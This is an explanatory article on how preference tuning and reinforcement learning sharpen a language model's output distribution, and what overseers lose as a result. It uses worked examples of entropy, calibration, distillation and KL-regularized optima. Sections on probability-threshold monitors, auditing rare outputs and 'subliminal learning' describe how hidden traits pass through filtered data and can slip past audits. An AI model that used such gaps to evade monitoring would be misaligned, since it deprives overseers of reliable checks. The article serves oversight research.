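# What oversight loses when post-training sharpens a language model's output distribution

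## What is an output distribution, and what does sharpening do to it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units in which the model reads and writes, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities at each step are the model's output distribution for the text so far. The term also covers the probabilities of whole answers, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

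Users normally see only the answer sampled from the distribution. The distribution also shows which other answers were likely and how their probabilities compared with that of the sampled answer. An overseer, meaning anyone who has to check the model, such as a developer, an outside auditor or the designer of an automatic monitor, can use this information. But the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant tends to concentrate the probability on fewer answers. How much an overseer loses, and whether the loss is permanent, depends on the kind of information and on where in the model the overseer looks.

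### From scores to probabilities

Inside the network, each layer turns one long list of numbers, the activations, into another. At the last step, as Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, sets it out, a matrix multiplies the final list and yields one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

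$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Software often stores the logarithm of each probability (the log-probability) because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

Suppose a question has four candidate answers, A to D, each a single token, with logits 2.485, 1.609, 0.693 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 12, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 20. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities are therefore 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

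Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. In bits, the formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, one bit for a fair coin and two bits for a fair choice among four options. The example distribution has an entropy of 1.49 bits. Since $2^{1.49}$ is about 2.8, it is about as uncertain as a fair choice among 2.8 answers.

Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of one third triples every logit, which cubes every exponential, so exponentials of 12, 5, 2 and 1 become 1,728, 125, 8 and 1. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one gives the same distribution.

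| Answer | Logit | Base model | After cubing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.485 | 0.60 | 0.928 |
| B | 1.609 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| C | 0.693 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Entropy | | 1.49 bits | 0.40 bits |

This is sharpening, which means any change that concentrates the distribution on fewer outcomes. The four answers are still in the same order, with A first, so a user who always takes the most likely answer will notice nothing. But their relative probabilities have changed. A was 12 times as likely as D and is now 1,728 times as likely.

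Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this holds generally for a single choice among fixed options. Lowering the temperature never changes the order of the options, and it always lowers the entropy unless all the options are tied. They also restate an older theorem that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. By that measure, the right-hand column is the smallest change that lowers the entropy from 1.49 bits to 0.40. Real training can change the distribution more than this, and can reorder the answers as well as widen the gaps between them.

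### Tokens and whole answers

In the example, each answer is a single token, so sharpening the token distribution is the same as sharpening the answer distribution. The two can differ when answers are longer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling each token at a low temperature is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show the difference between sharpening whole answers and sharpening token by token. Each answer is two tokens long, and the vocabulary is just *a* and *b*. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the second token is *a* with probability 0.9; after *b*, the two tokens are equally likely. The four answers *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* therefore have probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. Squaring these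 and rescaling gives the answers that start with *b* a total probability of 0.213. Halving the temperature at each token gives them 0.308, because the first token's new probabilities depend only on 0.6 and 0.4, not on how likely each second token is.

Lowering the temperature at each token can even raise the entropy of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which this happens over part of the temperature range, because lowering the temperature favors a first token that makes the second hard to predict. They built the model as a counterexample, and the effect is unlikely to be large in practice. Still, "the entropy of the model" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to tokens or to answers.

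### The stages of post-training

Developers train a base model only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders, all of which might follow such an opening on a web page.

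Post-training is all the training that comes after this, and it usually has several stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers still train the model by next-token prediction, but now on example answers to example requests, and it learns the format of a helpful reply.

Preference tuning uses judgments about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgments and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using a team of 40 contractors who wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Direct preference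 optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the preferences themselves with a simple cross-entropy loss, without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses a test instead of a judgment of taste. A program checks whether the final number is right or the code runs, and training makes the attempts that passed more probable.

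*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, released the model at every stage, plus variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Outsiders studying sharpening can therefore measure the output distribution before and after each step. Not every open release allows this. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model from Alibaba, has no public base version.

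### How much sharpening happens in practice

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures entropy at successive training stages in one family of 7-billion-parameter models. Average entropy per token was 1.175 in the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. It fell by about a third overall, mostly during DPO, the preference-training stage. The calculation uses only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so it misses any changes among less likely tokens.

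Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can narrow the output distribution much further. In *DeReason* (2026), a base model's entropy started at about 2.0, fell steeply in the first 20 training steps and settled below 0.10. A model already trained with supervised fine-tuning began the same reinforcement learning at about 0.30, so fine-tuning had already produced a large part of the narrowing.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts entropy into an effective number of choices per token, as in the 2.8 above. Across tasks, models after post-training had between a half and a fifth as many choices as their base versions. The drop was largest at the start of an answer, where the number could fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving an assistant's first few words nearly fixed before it writes them.

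Cubing removes 73 percent of the entropy in the four-answer example, which is between the DPO figure and the reinforcement-learning figure. The comparison is loose because those figures are averages over tokens, while the example is a distribution over answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimate the exponent directly by plotting the trained model's log-probabilities against those of its starting point and taking the slope. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 3 would mean cubing. In a small mathematics model, they found a slope of 1.14 after ordinary distillation (training a model to match another's probabilities) and 2.02 after a method they designed to sharpen. An exponent of 3 is therefore on the strong side, so the example shows sharpening clearly but isn't typical.

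Tuning does not always sharpen the output distribution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 models on random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, entropy rose, and benchmark scores collapsed in the model whose scores they tracked. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly. Tuning usually lowers entropy, because of what developers reward and how they build the training objective.

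### Calibration

Whether 0.928 is a better probability for A than 0.60 depends on how often A is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 of them right.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

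$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 questions all have the distribution in the table, and A is correct on 60 of them. The base model's calibration error is zero. Cubing raises the confidence to 0.928 but doesn't change any top answer, so accuracy stays at 0.60 and the error rises to about 0.33. If A is instead correct on 93 of the questions, the base model is underconfident, with an error of 0.33, and cubing nearly eliminates that error. Sharpening damages calibration only when it raises confidence more than it raises accuracy.

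A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence is informative either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. They also distinguish token probabilities from the confidence a model states in words and from behavior such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree, and users see only the last two. None of the nine recent model reports they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained a calibration result, so an overseer can't simply look the figures up.

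### What an overseer does with a distribution

One use is to monitor single answers. A monitor might pass any answer with a probability above 0.9 and send the rest to a person for review. It would send the base model's A for review but pass the sharpened model's A.

Another is to audit a model before release, which largely means looking for behavior that is rare in testing but will turn up once millions of people use the system. Suppose D is an answer the auditor would want to know about. The probability that D appears at least once in twenty samples is 0.64 for the base model and about 0.01 for the sharpened model. With the sharpened model, the auditor would need about 1,900 samples to expect to see D once.

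Overseers also try to elicit what a model knows but does not volunteer. If the correct answer is B, a probability of 0.25 on B is a strong clue, while 0.067 is a weaker one that is easier to dismiss as noise.

How badly sharpening hurts these uses depends on what the overseer can access. An overseer with the full logits can read D's log-probability after a single run of the model, whether it is −3.0 before sharpening or −7.5 after (in natural logarithms). Someone who knew that the change was an exact cubing could even reverse it with a cube root, but real tuning isn't guaranteed to be that regular. Access to full logits generally requires the model's weights. Some providers return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but D may have dropped off that list. Most outsiders have only sampled text, so the 1,900 samples are a real burden for them. Reading the model's internal activations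 also requires the weights. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property in the activations. Activations can carry information that never reaches the logits.

An overseer can lose three things. The first is the alternative answers B, C and D, which the model could have given but now almost never gives. The second is uncertainty, which distinguishes an answer with probability 0.60 from the same answer with probability 0.93. The third is latent knowledge, information that an overseer could read from the model's internal states but not from its answers. The table can't show whether latent knowledge is lost, because two models with identical output distributions may still differ in what their activations encode.

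## What do soft targets carry that a single answer does not?

In the four-answer example, sharpening shrank the probabilities of B, C and D, but the example couldn't show whether those probabilities held useful information. Research on distillation provides a way to measure this. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output distribution of another (the teacher), usually to get a small model that performs almost as well as a large one. If a student learns more from the teacher's whole distribution than from the correct answers alone, the rest of the distribution probably holds useful information.

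### How distillation works

Training a classifier or a language model normally means minimizing the cross-entropy between a target $t$ and the model's own probabilities $s$:

$$H(t, s) = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i$$

With a hard label, $t$ is one for the correct answer and zero for the rest. A soft target is a full probability distribution in place of the single correct answer. Either way, each training step pushes logit $i$ up or down in proportion to $t_i - s_i$. Suppose that a student starts out giving each of the four answers a probability of 0.25. The three possible targets then push its logits as follows:

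| Answer | Hard label A | Base model's distribution | Cubed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.75 | +0.35 | +0.678 |
| B | −0.25 | 0 | −0.183 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.246 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.249 |

The hard label pushes B, C and D down equally, while the base model's distribution gives each a different probability. In the cubed distribution, C is still eight times as likely as D, but both probabilities are so small that the student gets almost the same push on each.

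*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) deals with this by raising the temperature. The teacher's and student's logits are divided by the same number during training, and the student is then run at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 3 would exactly undo the cubing. The paper gives the example of a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, those probabilities might be reversed. They have almost no effect on the loss at a temperature of 1, but at 20 the relative weights of 2, 3 and 7 become 1, 0.50 and 0.35.

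The full loss combines the hard label $y$ with the softened distributions of teacher and student:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,H(y, s) + \beta\,T^2\,H(t^{(T)}, s^{(T)})$$

Softening shrinks the gradients by roughly $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes. At very high temperatures, the second term amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two models' logits. Even the most negative logits then count, which isn't always good because ordinary training hardly constrains them and they may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones.

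### What the wrong answers carry

Hinton and colleagues argue that the relative probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers show how it generalizes. For example, it may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Later papers call this information dark knowledge.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested soft targets on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on hard labels, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In speech recognition, a single distilled model kept more than 80 percent of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models.

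Their most telling experiment removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After the researchers raised the network's bias toward the class 3, it recognized 98.6 percent of them. They used the test set to choose the size of that correction, which inflates the second figure.

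### Two teachers with the same accuracy

A second teacher might give A a probability of 0.60 and split the rest evenly, with 0.133 each for B, C and D. It would have the same top answer and confidence as the base model, and therefore the same accuracy and expected calibration error. But its distribution would contain no information about how B differs from D, even though its entropy would be higher, at 1.60 bits against 1.49. A flatter distribution can therefore be less informative, and changing the temperature cannot restore the missing differences.

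Label smoothing, a common training technique, pushes real networks in this direction. It mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, so the correct class gets a target of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are 0.91 and 0.01. Label smoothing often improves accuracy and calibration, but it also penalizes any difference between the probabilities the network assigns to the wrong classes.

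Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that teachers trained with label smoothing were more accurate but produced less accurate students. On MNIST, a teacher trained with label smoothing had an error rate of 0.59 percent, against 0.67 percent for one trained with dropout, another way to prevent overfitting. But the student of the label-smoothed teacher had an error rate of 0.91 percent, against 0.74 percent for the student of the dropout teacher.

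To find out why, they plotted the activations in the layer just before the logits. Without smoothing, the images of a class formed a broad cluster, spread out according to how much each image resembled other classes. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and equally far apart. Two ImageNet classifiers differed in this way even though both were 80.9 percent accurate. In the one trained without smoothing, the poodle images spread gradually toward those of tench (a fish), so one could in principle measure how fish-like a particular poodle photograph was, but smoothing removed nearly all of this information.

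The researchers also estimated how much the gap between two logits reveals about which of 600 training images the network was given. The maximum is about 9.2 bits. Late in the smoothed network's training, the estimate was slightly above one bit, which is just enough to identify the class.

### How much is only regularization?

A teacher that is usually wrong can still help a student, which suggests that soft targets carry more than similarity between classes. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained a network for a single pass over CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and it reached an accuracy of 15.48 percent. Used as a teacher, it raised a student's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 for a fully trained version of the same network. Strong teachers also improved when weak students taught them.

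"Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization" concludes that regularization is at least as important to distillation as dark knowledge, the information in a teacher's soft targets about which classes are similar. Regularization is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. The distillation loss has the same form as label smoothing, with the teacher's distribution in place of the uniform one. In the paper's experiments, an artificial teacher with no similarity information helped about as much as ordinary distillation.

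This objection is a serious one for the MNIST comparison, because the small network that made 146 errors had no regularization. It doesn't explain the result with the missing threes, since a uniform target contains no information about what a 3 looks like. The 15-percent teacher also carried some information, since it performed fifteen times better than chance.

Results on ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection, also limit the objection. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation via Cross-Entropy* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a small network improved by 0.02 points with label smoothing, 0.24 with the artificial teacher and 1.13 with ordinary distillation. The paper then splits the distillation loss. Using only the teacher's probability for the correct class added 1.16 points, using only the relative probabilities of the wrong classes added 1.48, and combining the two added 2.06.

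Researchers also disagree about whether smoothing makes a model a worse teacher. According to *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022), Shen and colleagues reported in 2021 that smoothing moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier for a student to learn. The 2022 paper attributes much of the conflict to temperature.

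| Student's task | Temperature | Ordinary teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| | 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 |
| | 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 1 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| | 2 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| | 3 | 22.0 | 22.1 |

On ImageNet, the smoothed teacher does not hurt the student's accuracy at a temperature of 1, but it does at higher temperatures. The pattern is less clear with a larger student, and in translation, the only language task here, the smoothed teacher stays slightly ahead at all three temperatures. All three groups accept that smoothing removes information about similarity from the logits, although Shen and Chandrasegaran think some survives. They disagree about whether the student's accuracy suffers, but this matters less to an overseer, who wants the information for other reasons.

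### Overconfident teachers and the choice of divergence

Training a teacher on hard labels can also ruin its soft targets by pushing almost all the probability onto one class. The teacher's distribution then adds little to the hard label when the teacher is right, and the student learns a confident mistake when the teacher is wrong.

In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier, the teacher, with an extra reward for entropy on examples where it was wrong or unsure. The teacher became slightly less accurate, but the average accuracy of its small students on five tasks rose from 88.2 to 92.2 percent. Student accuracy rose from 80.6 to 90.6 percent on a task with 77 kinds of banking query. It did not improve on news stories with only four topics, as one would expect if the benefit comes from relations among many wrong answers. They tuned their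 settings on the banking task, so the ten-point gain there is probably somewhat high.

In language models, a student's entropy also depends on how the developer measures the mismatch between the two distributions. The two usual choices are the forward and the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s) = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t) = \sum_i s_i \log\frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

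The forward version, on the left, heavily penalizes a student that gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. The reverse version penalizes a student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and its value can stay fairly low even if the student drops some of the teacher's alternatives.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove an exact result for the forward version. Once training has converged, multiplying all the student's logits by a common factor can't reduce the loss any further. Setting that derivative to zero gives $\sum_i (s_i - t_i) z_i = 0$, averaged over contexts, where $z_i$ are the student's logits. Because $\log s_i$ differs from $z_i$ only by a constant, the equation also holds with $\log s_i$ in place of $z_i$. Rearranging it gives, again on average,

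$$H(s) = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)$$

After training with forward KL, the student's entropy exceeds its teacher's by exactly the mismatch that remains between them. Reverse KL does not guarantee this and usually lowers entropy. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 models into a small student on mathematics problems, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of which model wrote the training text.

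Distillation can remove many of a teacher's high-entropy tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens with an entropy of at least 1.0 made up 18.5 percent of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8 percent of those of a student distilled with reverse KL. Adding forward KL only where the teacher's entropy was high raised the largest student's chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts by 5 percentage points, so some of the dropped alternatives had been useful. An overseer who finds low entropy in a distilled model therefore can't assume that the teacher's entropy was also low.

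### Traits that travel through unrelated text

A distribution can also carry information that has no visible connection to the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait, and a student model fine-tuned on the numbers comes to prefer owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

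Blank and colleagues attribute most of the transfer to a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to a model's activations to shift its behavior. The instruction to love owls acts much like one. It also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate those changes ends up with a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

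In the original experiment, the student sees only sampled tokens, which are hard labels drawn from the teacher's distribution. Over many draws, these samples average out to that distribution, so they should eventually carry the same information as the full probabilities, but they are much noisier. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a known steering vector and measured how well a student recovered it from the same number sequences when trained on full distributions or on sampled tokens. A few hundred sequences were enough for almost perfect recovery with full distributions, but with sampled tokens the student fell well short even after tens of thousands.

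Some components of the vector barely affect the choice of numbers. Recovering them takes many training steps, which also amplify the sampling error in those components. Drawing new completions for old prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, which suggests that the obstacle was sampling error rather than a lack of varied examples.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared hard and soft supervision in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Soft targets again transferred preferences with less training than hard targets. Transfer was strongest when the loss covered only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,304. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from a top-10 loss, transfer of a preference for bears dropped sharply but not to zero. Much of this "subliminal" signal was therefore visible in the teacher's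 probabilities, which were raised for animal words even in text that never mentioned animals.

Researchers have not yet settled how general subliminal learning is. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those. Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights of their small model.

### From a student to an overseer

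The label-smoothing results suggest that someone reading a tuned model's logits should ask whether tuning has only stretched the gaps between them or has also erased differences among the less likely answers. A suitable temperature can undo a uniform stretch. It is unclear how often language models lose those differences, because the evidence comes mainly from image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. Müller and colleagues note that their translation model predicted only about 80 percent of training tokens correctly. It also had to place some 30,000 tokens in a space of 512 dimensions, which is too few dimensions for all the tokens to be equally far apart. Müller and colleagues left distillation in that setting to future work.

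Subliminal learning calls for more caution, since a person may not be able to interpret the signal that trains a student. An auditor who noticed that a model wrote certain numbers too often would have no reason to suspect a preference for owls. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can absorb a slight shift in number frequencies because it shares the teacher's internal directions. Other models pick up much less. In the hard-label experiments of Tang and colleagues, when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up giving the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo architectures, the share was 14 percent and the median gain was 2.5 points.

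An auditor has a better chance with the full distribution than with a single answer. In the soft-target experiments, words related to the chosen animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model. Most of the other changes in the top ten were unrelated to animals, so the auditor would still need the untuned model for comparison and some idea of what to look for.

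## Why does preference tuning sharpen the distribution?

A preference-tuned model usually has a narrower output distribution than the model it started from. Some narrowing would occur even if training worked perfectly, because the best solution to the training problem can itself be a narrow distribution. Human raters add to the narrowing by favoring familiar text, and the gradient steps used to reach the solution add to it as well. The cause matters because a perfectly solved objective changes the probabilities by a simple formula, while gradient steps can distort them in ways that depend on the whole course of training.

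### The optimum of the penalized objective

In RLHF, developers train a model to earn a high reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the same model before preference tuning. They maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one sum:

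$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to one, but dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, the optimal model is $\pi^*$. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls it the reward-tilted reference. It is the reference probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. DPO starts from the same formula, so in principle it has the same optimum.

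Suppose that the four-answer distribution is the reference, and that B earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other three answers.

| Answer | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.420 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.475 | 0.9999 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.070 | 0.00002 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.00001 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 0.002 |

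No answer's probability reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. But at β = 0.01 an auditor would need about 110,000 samples to expect to see D once. The formula does not always sharpen the distribution. At β = 1 the entropy rises slightly, because the reward is higher for an answer that was not already the most likely. The effect depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β.

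In practice β is often very small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) takes 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if developers drop the penalty altogether, nothing stops the model from putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

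In every column of the table, A remains 12 times as likely as D, because the two earn the same reward and the tilt multiplies both by the same factor. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, contrary to a common intuition, loosening the penalty cannot help a rare good answer catch up with a common one that earns the same reward, because the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β.

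Their paper also argues that a flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either reverse or forward KL. The usual explanation for lost variety, that reverse KL drops alternatives forward KL would keep, holds only when a model is too simple to match its target. A forward-KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but equally rewarded answers still keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. On this account, a narrow model is often the correct solution to the objective its developers chose.

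### Preference collapse

People disagree about which answer is better, and a reward model represents their disagreement as a gap between two rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice in RLHF, the share of raters who prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A 51–49 split in preferences corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.04. If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, the optimal policy reproduces the 51–49 split when the penalty weight β is 1. The split becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. With no penalty, the policy always gives the majority's answer.

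Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority's preference has almost no effect on the tuned model's output. They trace it to the reference model as well as to β. Even at β = 1, the tuned model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives answer 1 odds of 99 to 1, but 70 percent of raters prefer answer 2, the optimal tuned model still gives answer 1 odds of about 98 to 2. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, since the calculation already assumes one, and neither would replacing the KL penalty with another divergence of the same general family.

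To test whether real reference models are that lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token, so a short answer can easily be millions of times as likely as a long one. The experiment shows large imbalances between individual texts, but it doesn't show that opinions disappear. A minority opinion can be expressed in many different texts, and its total probability may be substantial even if each of them is far less likely than some shorter answer.

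### Raters who favor familiar text

So far the rewards have been whatever raters wanted them to be. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after its prompting remedy for lost variety, argue that the ratings themselves push toward typical answers. They cite psychological research in which people liked familiar, easily processed text more and were readier to believe it. As a measure of familiarity they use the log-probability of the text under a base model, and they split the reward into true merit and a typicality bias of strength α:

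$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

When this reward goes into the formula for the optimum, the second term becomes a power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. If A, B, C and D are equally good, the optimum is the cubed distribution from the running example, in which A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.928. Without the bias, equally good answers would have kept their ratios. The effect should therefore be strongest where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes or stories.

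The best evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. The pairs were matched for correctness but not for other merits. Typical text may also be clearer or better organized, and raters who reward clarity are not showing a bias, so the fitted values could overstate α.

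A broader test used five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, consistently above chance. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the test did not hold correctness fixed and base models may assign higher probability to good answers. One of the datasets also used GPT-4 as the rater.

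The 0.57 has to be rescaled before it goes into the exponent, because it was fitted to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 100-token answer, that means dividing by 100, which gives 0.0057. The exponent is then 1.06 at β = 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, and 1.57 at β = 0.01. The measured bias looks real, but how much it sharpens the distribution depends on how weak the KL penalty is.

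Collecting more ratings would not remove the raters' bias toward conventional responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that perfectly captures the raters' preferences also captures this bias.

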